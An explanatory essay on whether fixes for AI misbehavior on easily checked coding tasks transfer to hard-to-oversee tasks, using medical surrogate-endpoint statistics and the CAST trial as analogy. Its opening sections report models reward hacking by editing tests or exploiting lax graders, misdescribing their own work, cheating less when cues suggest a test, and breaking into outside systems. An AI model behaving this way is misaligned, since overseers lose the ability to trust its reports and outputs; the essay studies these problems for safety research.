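# When Gains on Easily Checked AI Tasks Can Be Trusted on Tasks Nobody Can Check

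## The problem: training where answers can be checked, relying on AI where they cannot

AI developers train their models heavily on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as repairing a program until its tests pass. They also correct bad behavior on these tasks, because cheating is easier to catch when the answer is known. People then use the same models for tasks whose results nobody can readily check, and developers hope the correction carries over. Regulators make a similar inference when they approve a drug because it lowers cholesterol, before anyone knows whether it prevents deaths. Statisticians have spent more than three decades working out when that inference holds.

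A developer might change how it trains a model that cheats on coding tests and find that the cheating almost stops. The developer might then give the model the write-up of a safety experiment and ask whether the experiment is sound. No test suite exists to check that answer. The model could miss a flaw, or express more confidence than its reading of the write-up supports, and its answer might look just like a careful one.

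Companies already use models in roughly this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the dangers of the company's own Claude models and includes a review of that assessment by Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic gave the model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and made three criticisms, which Anthropic called fair. One was that a section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic's staff could confirm each criticism, but to confirm that the review had missed nothing, they would have had to redo the whole review more thoroughly than the model had.

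Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Mythos 5.1, came out a few weeks later. It reports that in an automated audit, the model falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than its predecessors. It also again includes a review by Claude, this time of the company's alignment assessment (its study of whether the model behaves as people intend). A reader who wants to rely on the review has to guess whether the improvement extends to reviews like this one.

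### Rewards that a program can compute

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely. For coding tasks, the grader is usually a program that applies the model's patch (the proposed change to the code), runs a set of tests, and gives a reward if they pass. Nobody has to read the patch, so developers can train on many of these tasks.

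The reward depends only on what the tests cover, so a model can score well by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. This is called *reward hacking*. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents (models that work through many steps with software tools), lists several ways to do it. An agent can look up the original human fix, read leaked information about it, edit the tests, or write code that fits the visible tests and little else. Some of these methods produce a good patch. The problem is then how the agent got it, which tests of the finished code can't detect.

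In other cases the tests are too lax. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) defines an exploit as a patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference solution. Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for 28 of the tasks in the audit. Across 134 public submissions, success rates on those 28 tasks were 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks that people had rated equally difficult, so some of what looks like coding skill probably comes from lenient tests. The tests were also hard to fix. Of the repair tests that language models wrote, 61.9% failed on the reference solution itself, and of seven tasks that an AI judge reported as repaired, only one was. Even coding tasks with tests are therefore checkable only to a degree. Still, the researchers could find these faults by running the code, whereas there is nothing similar to run for a verdict on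 a safety experiment.

A *behavioral fix* is a change to training meant to remove a bad behavior, such as cheating or overstating results. For example, developers might penalize attempts that a monitor flags, or add examples of honest conduct. This is slightly different from closing a loophole. *The Verification Horizon* describes switching off network access for tasks that do not need it. This stops an agent from looking up the answer on those tasks, but it does not show what the agent would do with access.

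Developers check whether a fix has worked by counting how often the model still cheats. Coding tasks with no honest solution make cheating easy to count, because any attempt that passes must have cheated. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default.

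A model's measured cheating rate can fall while the model still misdescribes its own work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in environments that tempt models to cheat. The cheating rate was near zero in almost all of them and about 10% on average, compared with about 30% for the next-best model. In some attempts that the graders had marked as cheating, the model had misdescribed its own solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. These cases looked like grader errors until they were read closely. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did often cheat, adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut the rate from 34% to 7%. The results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, part of the improvement on tests depends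 on signs that the model is being tested, and those signs may be missing in ordinary use.

### Four reasons a task may be hard to check

According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, AIs oversell their work and leave it unfinished mostly on larger tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. But "hard to check" covers several situations, and developers can do more about some than others.

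Sometimes people could check any one AI output, but there are too many to check them all. After Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched its records for other cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, which were too many for any staff to read. An earlier, quicker search had relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts, among which Anthropic later found a fourth break-in. A developer can still check a random sample carefully and estimate the failure rate in the rest, although rare failures require a large sample.

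**Delay.** It is hard to tell right away whether a research idea is good. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues on the AI Security Institute's alignment team, points out that benchmark scores eventually show whether an idea for improving AI capabilities was good. The scores may come too late to reward the attempts that produced the idea, but a developer can still check how well the early, quick judgments predicted them.

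**Flawed human judgment.** Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. On crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, experts reliably agree on what counts as correct. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, but people can often judge them well anyway. They can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, without being able to say exactly how. The lack of criteria does harm when human judgment is systematically wrong. The paper's example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon it. In 1880, a panel of leading physicists would have accepted an answer that assumed the aether existed, however large the panel was.

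Training on people's approval makes this worse, because the errors that survive tend to be those that people fail to notice. Checking a sample carefully does not help, since the careful checkers miss the same errors. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* calls this difficulty a lack of ground truth. People can correct a model and try again when they can read a transcript and tell whether it is problematic, but not once the work is too complex for them to follow.

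**Danger in testing the result.** Some failures would be obvious but are too harmful to wait for. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but may kill them, while an experiment in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a body. Someone training a model to make money can move along this trade-off in small steps, from a virtual trading account to a real one and then to running a company. Alignment research may have no such steps. Nobody can release a misaligned system far more capable than humans, observe the catastrophe and then correct the training. The note leaves open whether any alignment tasks have fairly safe and fairly direct feedback. It also links the dispute to how continuous progress is from one model to the next, presumably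 because lessons from today's models are more likely to hold for a successor that differs only a little.

A *hard-to-oversee task* is one where the available human judgment of the output is systematically unreliable, or where testing the result is too slow or dangerous. A task that is merely expensive to check doesn't qualify, because people can check a sample of the outputs. Judging a safety experiment can easily be a hard-to-oversee task. Experts may share a wrong assumption about what the experiment measures, and the decisive test would be to release the model and watch what happens, which the experiment was meant to make unnecessary.

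### The true task and the training proxy

Bowkis and colleagues worry about this because AI developers hope to hand over a growing share of safety research to AI agents, with each generation of models helping to produce the evidence that the next one is safe. They set aside *scheming*, in which a model strategically pursues a hidden objective. They argue that even without sabotage, the research could contain errors that no reviewer catches, and the resulting safety assessment could be convincing but wrong. Most fields correct such errors by trial and error, but in alignment a trial may involve releasing a dangerous system.

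If human ratings are unreliable on the tasks that matter, one alternative is to train on something easier and rely on transfer. The paper calls the task the agent is meant to perform the *true task*, and a related task that is easier to train for the *training proxy*. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the training proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. (Below, *proxy task* means any easily checked task used to train or test behavior wanted elsewhere.) There is some reason to expect transfer in this example, because a model that predicts the results well may have learned what drives honest and dishonest behavior. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model has learned to predict bad measurements.

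In a footnote, Bowkis and colleagues separate three claims that a transfer argument needs:

1. During training, the proxy and the true task are tightly coupled, so that good performance on the proxy reliably indicates good performance on the true task.
2. They stay coupled when the model moves from training to real use, where the inputs and circumstances differ.
3. The performance itself also survives that move.

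The claims can fail separately. In the coding case, the first claim fails if the fix taught the model only to leave test files alone, which doesn't affect how it interprets an experiment. Even if the fix made the model more candid in general during training, the second claim fails if the model still codes honestly in real use but slants its judgments of experiments. The third claim fails if the old cheating returns under real working conditions.

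Bowkis and colleagues find the last two claims less worrying than the first because there are promising techniques for maintaining performance after release, such as online learning, which continues training on data from real use. That seems too optimistic for the second claim. Continued training requires a score, and for a hard-to-oversee task the only trustworthy score is still the one on the proxy. Online learning can keep a model performing well on coding tasks without showing whether coding performance still indicates anything about performance on hard-to-oversee tasks.

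The main difficulty is that nobody can measure transfer directly without a way to score the true task. Suppose a developer measures cheating on coding tests and finds that a fix cuts it from 40% of attempts to 2%. The developer still does not know how often the AI gives unsound verdicts on safety experiments, either before or after the fix, and cannot find out by running more coding tests.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. Researchers could come to understand generalization well enough to predict transfer without observing it. They could also learn to evaluate the true task better through *scalable oversight*, which uses AI help or structured procedures, such as a debate between two AI systems, to let people judge work they could not judge alone. For experiments in the meantime, Bowkis and colleagues propose stand-ins with known answers, either tasks that experts can judge but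 laypeople cannot, or research problems solved after the model's training data ends. Researchers can measure transfer to a stand-in, but they need a further argument to conclude that it extends to tasks nobody can score.

### The same inference in medicine

Medical researchers have terms for this situation. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, use standard definitions in which a clinical endpoint reflects how a patient "feels, functions or survives", and a *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement intended to substitute for it. They write S for the surrogate and T for the *true endpoint*, the outcome that matters. Surrogates allow smaller, quicker and cheaper trials and give patients earlier access to new drugs.

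In a *randomized trial*, chance decides which patients receive the treatment (Z = 1) and which receive a placebo or an existing drug (Z = 0). The two groups are otherwise alike on average, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the treatment, within the limits of chance variation. The *treatment effect* on T is the average of T in the group with Z = 1 minus the average of T in the group with Z = 0, and the effect on S is defined the same way. A trial of a heart drug may record cholesterol after a few months as S, instead of waiting years to count deaths as T. If cholesterol falls, regulators may infer that the drug will save lives. This kind of inference failed in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, where drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths.

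The terms carry over to AI training fairly directly.

| Medicine | AI training |
|---|---|
| Treatment | A training change, such as a behavioral fix |
| Control group | The same model trained without the change |
| Randomized trial | One training change, with both versions of the model tested on both kinds of task |
| Effect on the surrogate endpoint (S) | The change in behavior on easily checked tasks |
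| Effect on the true endpoint (T) | The change in behavior on hard-to-oversee tasks |

Unlike doctors with their patients, AI developers can start from two identical copies of a model and train them differently in a single respect. But T is harder for them to measure. Medical researchers can count deaths if they wait long enough, so they could go back and find out which surrogates had been misleading. On a hard-to-oversee task, developers may never be able to measure T, however long they wait.

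The bottom two rows of the table are about effects, which a correlation between S and T is not enough to establish. Models that cheat less on coding tests might also give sounder verdicts on experiments simply because more careful developers made them. A developer could not infer from that pattern whether a fix that reduces the cheating will improve the verdicts.

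## Statistical criteria that use a single trial

In the 1980s, medical researchers often chose surrogates by correlation. One published definition required an endpoint that was easier to measure than the outcome of interest and "sufficiently well correlated" with it. The biostatistician Ross Prentice thought this too loose. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), he wanted a surrogate to give clear information about whether the treatments being compared differ in their effect on the outcome of interest. A correlated measurement may not do that. For example, AIDS patients tend to die sooner when their count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, drops, but *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) points out that a drop in the count is not a valid surrogate for survival.

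### Prentice's definition and criteria

Analysts of a trial usually start from a *null hypothesis*, the assumption that the treatment makes no difference, and reject it if the data would be very surprising were it true. Under Prentice's definition, S is a surrogate for T if a test of the null hypothesis for S is also a valid test of the null hypothesis for T. Buyse and Molenberghs put this in symbols, where f stands for a probability distribution and the vertical bar means "given":

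f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T)

In words, the treatment leaves S unchanged exactly when it leaves T unchanged. Checking this directly would take many separate experiments, so analysts use criteria that they can apply to the data of one trial:

1. f(T | Z) ≠ f(T): the treatment affects T.
2. f(S | Z) ≠ f(S): the treatment affects S.
3. f(T | S) ≠ f(T): S predicts T.
4. f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S): for anyone who knows S, learning which treatment the patient received adds nothing to the prediction of T.

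Prentice's paper relies on the last two conditions. It states them for the time until an event such as death, so S is a patient's whole history of measurements up to a given moment, and the event's rate at that moment replaces f. Condition 4, sometimes called the *surrogacy criterion*, requires treated and untreated patients with the same S to have the same prospects for T.

The reason this matters is easiest to see when S and T are each either good or poor. The chance of a good T in one arm of the trial is then

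P(T good | Z) = P(T good | S good, Z) × P(S good | Z) + P(T good | S poor, Z) × P(S poor | Z)

Under the surrogacy criterion, the first factor of each product does not depend on Z, so the treatment can change T only by changing how many patients have a good S.

Suppose a treatment raises the share of patients with a good S from 40% to 60%. In both arms, T is good for 80% of the patients with a good S and for 30% of the rest. With 1,000 patients in each arm, the numbers are as follows.

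| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good S | 400 | 600 |
| Good T among them | 320 (80%) | 480 (80%) |
| Patients with a poor S | 600 | 400 |
| Good T among them | 180 (30%) | 120 (30%) |
| Good T in the whole arm | 500 (50%) | 600 (60%) |

T improves by 10 percentage points, which is the 20-point gain in S multiplied by the 50-point difference in T between patients with a good S and those with a poor S. S therefore accounts for the whole effect.

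If the drug also has a side effect that lowers every treated patient's chance of a good T by 5 points, the share with a good S still rises by 20 points, but the share with a good T rises by only 5. If the side effect lowers that chance by 15 points, the share with a good T falls by 5 points, even though S improved and patients with a good S are still more likely to have a good T. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. In both cases the surrogacy criterion fails, because treated patients no longer have the same chance of a good T as untreated patients with the same S.

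Berger (2004), in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, showed that the surrogacy criterion on its own supports an inference from an effect on T to an effect on S. Drug developers need the opposite inference. When S has only two values, adding the requirement that S predicts T makes that inference valid, but with three values it may not. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed data in which T is good for 20% of patients with a low S, 50% with a middling S and 80% with a high S, whatever the treatment. The treatment shrinks the middling group from 60% of patients to 20%, while the low group grows from 10% to 30% and the high group from 30% to 50%. These shifts cancel out, so 56% of patients have a good T in either arm. A test on S would detect a large effect of the treatment, although it has no effect on T. Prentice had ruled out such cancellations with a further condition.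 He expected the condition to do little harm in most cases, but said that analysts must justify it from what they know about how T depends on S.

### What the surrogacy criterion demands of a surrogate

Prentice's definition defines a surrogate relative to the treatments being compared. Blood pressure readings may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of cholesterol drugs, which work differently. Similarly, two behavioral fixes might cut cheating on coding tests by the same amount, but the criterion could hold for only one of them.

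*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* uses causal diagrams to distinguish three cases. A treatment may affect survival entirely through the surrogate, partly through it, or by a route unconnected to its effect on the surrogate. The surrogacy criterion is meant to identify the first case, which is rare for a drug that acts on the whole body. In Prentice's example, where tumor shrinkage is the surrogate for survival, the criterion fails if one of the treatments is toxic enough to kill patients. If the surrogate records only whether the tumor disappeared, the criterion can also fail when one treatment shrinks more of the remaining tumors, since patients whose tumors partly shrank may live longer.

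Defining S carefully helps, but the requirements can conflict. Prentice's main example is breast cancer screening, where researchers hoped to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. The death rate must be the same with and without screening, both among women who have such a diagnosis and among women who don't. For women without the diagnosis, this requires a definition of "advanced" broad enough that the cancers left out carry almost no risk. For women with it, the definition must be narrow enough that having been screened no longer affects their chance of dying. There may be no definition that meets both requirements.

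A treatment can also help patients without changing the surrogate. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) gives the example of gamma interferon for chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder. The surrogate was how well patients' cells killed bacteria. In a trial, the drug had no measurable effect on this but cut the rate of recurrent serious infections about threefold, so anyone judging it by the surrogate would have rejected an effective drug.

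Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that meet his standard. He cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the intervention produced important differences in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol but not the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. One explanation he considered is that lowering a risk factor may take years to have its full benefit and may never undo earlier damage. Two people with the same cholesterol today could then face different risks if one lowered it only recently.

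### Why data can refute the criterion but hardly confirm it

To check the surrogacy criterion, researchers need a trial that measured both S and T, but many trials measure only S. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their primary outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. The guideline asks trial teams to consider recording the true endpoint as well, partly so that others can test the surrogate later.

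Buyse and Molenberghs had data on both endpoints for 190 patients with age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually destroys vision. The trial randomly assigned 87 of them to a high dose of interferon-alpha and 103 to a placebo. T was the loss of at least three lines on a vision chart after one year, and S was the loss of at least two lines after six months. The drug turned out to be harmful. After a year, 47 patients on interferon had lost at least three lines and 40 had not, compared with 39 and 64 on placebo. Dividing 47/40 by 39/64 gives an *odds ratio* of 1.93, where 1 would mean no effect. The odds ratio for S was almost the same, at 2.01. Both effects were statistically significant, and S predicted T very strongly, with an odds ratio of about 19.

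The surrogacy criterion implies that the treatment's effect on T vanishes after adjusting for S, which means comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same S. Adjustment reduced the odds ratio to 1.44, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). If the treatment made no difference beyond S, a discrepancy at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time, so the data do not refute the criterion.

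They do not confirm it either. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of about 0.7 to 3 for the adjusted odds ratio. That range includes both 1, which would mean that S accounts for the entire effect, and 1.93, the odds ratio before any adjustment. A test can show that a difference exists, but failing to find one may only mean that the trial was too small. A trial with 20 patients would almost never refute a surrogate, so small trials make surrogates look better. Prentice accepted that data alone could not settle the matter and expected researchers to support the criterion with a biological argument.

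### The proportion of the effect that the surrogate explains

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed in 1992 to estimate how much of the effect passes through S instead of testing whether all of it does. Let β be the effect of the treatment on T and β_S the effect that remains after adjustment for S. The *proportion explained* is

PE = (β − β_S) / β = 1 − β_S / β

PE is 1 if no treatment effect remains after adjusting for S, and 0 if the adjustment makes no difference. Under the proposal, a surrogate is acceptable if the lower end of the confidence interval for PE is above a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.75. Whoever wants to use the surrogate must then show that it meets this standard, so a small trial no longer helps their case.

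For endpoints with two possible values, Buyse and Molenberghs measure effects as logarithms of odds ratios. In the eye trial, β is 0.66 and β_S is 0.36, so PE is 0.45. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.30 to 4.35, which is compatible with S explaining none of the effect or several times all of it. The interval is wide because PE is a ratio with an uncertain denominator. Freedman and colleagues calculated that a useful estimate of PE requires an effect on T more than four times its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. In the eye trial, the effect was a little over two times its standard error. With ten times as many patients and the same proportions, the interval would have shrunk to between 0.22 and 0.75, but researchers who know the effect on T that precisely no longer need a surrogate for that treatment. In an example from Molenberghs, a trial needs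 about 4,000 patients and five years to determine whether a drug prevents deaths after a heart attack, but 200 patients and 90 minutes to check whether the coronary artery has reopened.

PE has another fault that a larger trial would not fix. It can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so it is not really a proportion. Take the drug whose side effect lowers T by 5 points in every patient. The drug's overall effect on T is +5 points, and its effect after adjustment for S is −5 points, so PE = 1 − (−5/5) = 2, which means that S "explains" 200% of the effect. A reader who saw only that PE was high could think S was an excellent surrogate, although the benefit predicted from S was twice what patients received.

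### Relative effect and adjusted association

Buyse and Molenberghs replaced PE with two quantities that are easier to interpret. The *relative effect* is the effect on T divided by the effect on S:

RE = β / α

where α is the treatment's effect on S. In the example without side effects, RE is 10/20, or 0.5, so each point gained on S brings half a point on T. The *adjusted association* measures how closely S and T go together among patients who received the same treatment. It concerns prediction for a single patient, while RE concerns the prediction of a treatment's average effect.

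In the eye trial, the adjusted association was an odds ratio of 18.5 (confidence interval 8.9 to 38.8). Patients who had lost two lines at six months were far more likely than others in the same arm to have lost three lines at a year. RE was 0.94, which would be almost ideal, but its interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15. Molenberghs reports a similar contrast in other diseases. The eye figures in the table below differ from those above because they are based on vision scores instead of counts of lost lines. For the two cancers, S is the time until the disease progresses or the patient dies, and T is the time until death. In the table, an adjusted association of 1 would be perfect, and 95% confidence intervals are in parentheses.

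| | Macular degeneration | Advanced ovarian cancer | Advanced colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion explained | 0.61 (−0.19 to 1.41) | 1.34 (0.73 to 1.95) | 0.51 (−4.97 to 5.99) |
| Relative effect | 1.51 (−0.46 to 3.49) | 0.65 (0.36 to 0.95) | 1.59 (−15.49 to 18.67) |
| Adjusted association | 0.74 (0.68 to 0.81) | 0.94 (0.94 to 0.95) | 0.73 (0.70 to 0.76) |

In colorectal cancer, the adjusted association is strong and precisely estimated, but the data are compatible with almost any value of RE. The treatment had almost no effect on either endpoint, so RE is the ratio of two numbers near zero. Each patient adds information about the association between S and T, but the whole trial yields only one estimate of the treatment effect on each. Researchers can easily become confident in a surrogate because it predicts patients' outcomes well, while still knowing very little about what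 it implies for a treatment's effect.

The two quantities also explain the odd behavior of PE. For endpoints that follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, Molenberghs gives the relation

PE = λ × ρ / RE

where ρ is the adjusted association, here a correlation, and λ is the spread of T divided by the spread of S. Because RE is in the denominator, PE rises as RE falls. The less of the effect on S that reaches T, the larger the proportion that S appears to explain. The side effect in the example halved RE from 0.5 to 0.25 and doubled PE from 1 to 2.

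RE also has a weakness, because it extrapolates from a single trial. To predict a new drug's effect on T, a developer multiplies the drug's effect on S by the ratio from the old trial. On a graph of effects on T against effects on S, this means drawing a straight line from the origin through the old trial's result. Molenberghs describes it as "regression through the origin, based on one point!" Using this line requires assuming that a treatment with no effect on S has no effect on T, and that the ratio is the same for strong and weak treatments.

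The drug in the earlier example improved S by 20 points and T by 5. Each point gained on S raises T by half a point, and the side effect lowers T by 5 points. A line through the origin also fits this trial exactly, but its slope of 0.25 predicts that a weaker dose, which improves S by 5 points, will improve T by 1.25. If the weaker dose has the same side effect, T will instead fall by 2.5 points.

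### Principal surrogacy

All the methods that adjust for S share a causal problem. Randomization makes the two arms alike at the start of a trial, but S is measured later, after the treatment has influenced it. Untreated patients with a poor S include people whom the drug would have helped, while treated patients with a poor S are mostly people whom it failed to help, and who may have been sicker from the beginning. Comparing these two groups is not a fair test of the treatment, even though comparing the full arms is. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* attributes to the statisticians Joffe and Greene the related objection that the model behind Prentice's criteria leaves out common causes of S and T, such as a patient's general health. A trial can therefore satisfy the surrogacy criterion even if the treatment's effect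 on S did not cause its effect on T.

Frangakis and Rubin responded in 2002 with a definition based on *potential outcomes*. Each patient has two potential values of the surrogate, S(0) without the treatment and S(1) with it, and likewise T(0) and T(1). The pair S(0), S(1) is fixed before the trial begins, like a patient's age, so researchers can legitimately group patients by it. Within such a group, called a *principal stratum*, the difference between T(1) and T(0) is a causal effect of the treatment.

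Weir and Taylor give the two requirements that Frangakis and Rubin set. *Causal necessity* means that the treatment has no effect on T among patients whose S it doesn't change, those with S(0) = S(1). *Statistical generalizability* means that S must predict T well in a future study that records only S. A treatment that never affects T would satisfy causal necessity, so *Hard, harder, hardest* also looks for some effect on T among patients whose S does change.

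This can give a different result from Prentice's criterion, as the example with 1,000 patients per arm shows. If the treatment never turns a good S into a poor one, the patients fall into three strata, and at least two different accounts of these strata fit the trial's results. Each entry gives the share of patients with a good T, first without the treatment and then with it.

| Stratum | Share of patients | Account A | Account B |
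|---|---|---|---|
| S good either way | 40% | 80% → 80% | 80% → 80% |
| S good only with treatment | 20% | 30% → 80% | 50% → 80% |
| S poor either way | 40% | 30% → 30% | 20% → 30% |

Both accounts reproduce every number in the earlier table, including the 10-point gain in T, and both satisfy the surrogacy criterion. Under account A, the whole gain comes from patients whose S the treatment improved, so causal necessity holds. Under account B, those patients contribute only 6 points. The other 4 come from patients whose S stayed poor, so the treatment must have helped them in some other way. The surrogacy criterion does not detect this extra benefit because the patients whose S could improve were healthier to begin with, and the resulting bias exactly hides it. A later drug that improved S equally but lacked the extra benefit would improve T by 10 points under account A and by 6 under account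 B.

Enrolling more patients would not show which account is true, because researchers see S(1) for a treated patient and S(0) for an untreated one, but never both for the same person. A treated patient with a good S could belong to either of the first two rows of the table, and the trial gives no way to tell which. If a measurement taken before treatment predicts how S will respond, Gilbert and Hudgens propose using it to estimate the missing value. How well this works depends on how good the prediction is. AI developers can observe both S(0) and S(1) directly by running both versions of a model on the same coding task, but the coding task has no T of its own when the outcome that matters is conduct on a different task.

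### Causal effects, causal association and the next treatment

Joffe and Greene sorted the methods for evaluating surrogates into two approaches, which Weir and Taylor summarize. The *causal-effects* approach, which includes Prentice's criteria, combines the effect of the treatment on S with the effect of S on T to work out the effect of the treatment on T. The *causal-association* approach relates the treatment's effect on S to its effect on T and uses that relationship for prediction. Principal surrogacy belongs to the second approach despite its causal vocabulary, because it compares the treatment's effects on S and T without estimating the effect of S on T.

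The causal-effects approach suits cases where researchers understand the mechanism well. Its weak point is the step from S to T. A trial can randomize who receives a drug but not whose cholesterol falls, so it does not reveal the effect of cholesterol on survival without further assumptions. The causal-association approach can do without that step, because a surrogate that causes nothing might still be useful for prediction, as long as treatments that improve it reliably improve T as well. But checking that reliability takes data from many treatments, or at least many groups of patients, and one trial provides a single pair of average effects. According to Weir and Taylor, vaccine researchers have mostly adopted causal-effects methods and cancer researchers causal-association methods.

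Under either approach, using the surrogate for a new treatment requires an assumption that the original trial cannot test. Buyse and Molenberghs say that the relationships among the effects must be essentially the same for the new treatment as for the old, and they doubt this when the new treatment works in a substantially different way. Prentice was willing to extend a surrogate to closely related treatments, such as from one breast screening schedule to another. That seems reasonable, but the judgment that two treatments are closely related comes from biology, not the trial data.

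More patients would not remove the need for that judgment. With ten times as many patients, the interval for RE in the eye trial would have narrowed from 0.20–3.15 to 0.73–1.20. Researchers would then have known fairly well how interferon's effect on vision at six months relates to its effect at one year, but not how much that ratio varies between drugs, which they can estimate only from trials of several drugs.

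## Randomized trials that overturned trusted surrogates

Until 1989, doctors gave hundreds of thousands of heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, believing this would keep them alive. A randomized trial then found that two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate. Trials have since overturned other surrogates, such as cholesterol, bone density and tumor growth, for varying reasons.

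### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack later have *premature beats*, extra heartbeats that start early in the lower chambers of the heart. Most of these people feel nothing, but those with frequent premature beats are more likely to die suddenly. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) notes that these beats predict cardiac death independently of how well the heart pumps. Doctors therefore expected to prevent deaths by giving patients drugs that removed the beats. In NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), the cardiologist Mike Lauer recalls that many thought a placebo trial would be unethical because it seemed obvious to them that the drugs worked.

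The evidence from earlier trials was weaker than this confidence suggests. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry record for the *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, only beta-blockers had reduced deaths after a heart attack, and they affect the heart in several ways, so the benefit may not have come from suppressing premature beats. Trials of other rhythm drugs had found no significant benefit, but most were small and did not select patients with frequent premature beats. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute ran a 500-patient pilot study to see whether a larger trial was feasible. The pilot went well but was too small to show whether the drugs affected mortality.

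The full trial, CAST, began enrolling patients at 27 centers in June 1987. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) lists the entry rules. Patients had to have survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and have at least six premature beats an hour on a portable recorder. The trial excluded anyone whose irregular heartbeat caused fainting.

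Every patient first took one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) while doctors looked for a drug and dose that suppressed the premature beats. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase (*Preliminary report*, 1989). The drugs suppressed the premature beats, the trial's surrogate, in 1,727 of them, or 75%. Only these patients went on to the randomized phase, in which neither they nor their doctors knew who was receiving the active drug and who was receiving a placebo.

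All the patients randomized in CAST had already responded to a drug, so if suppressing premature beats saved lives, it should have saved them here. The trial compared responders on a drug with responders on a placebo, which avoided a misleading comparison with non-responders. Across CAST and its successor, patients whose premature beats were easy to suppress had a 41% lower rate of cardiac arrest and death from arrhythmia than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. Adjusting for differences such as earlier heart failure reduced the gap only to 34%. A doctor who compared responders with non-responders would have seen the responders live longer, and could easily have given the drug the credit.

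After an average of ten months, the results for encainide and flecainide were as follows.

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |

The difference in total mortality was about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The trial's planners had not expected it. DeMets's *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, a set of lecture slides by a biostatistician, describes the trial as having a formal stopping boundary for benefit but only an advisory one for harm. Maloney's *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989) reports that the safety board was surprised when it reviewed the data that April. The investigators stopped both drugs within days.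 The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them at the time.

Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems, mostly shock after a new heart attack, caused 17 and 5. Nonfatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, so a doctor watching for side effects would have had little warning.

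Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, point out that the manufacturers' earlier data on more than 3,000 patients had given no indication of the danger either. Part of the reason may be that some heart patients die whatever their doctors do. Without a placebo group, nobody can tell a death that a drug caused from one that it failed to prevent.

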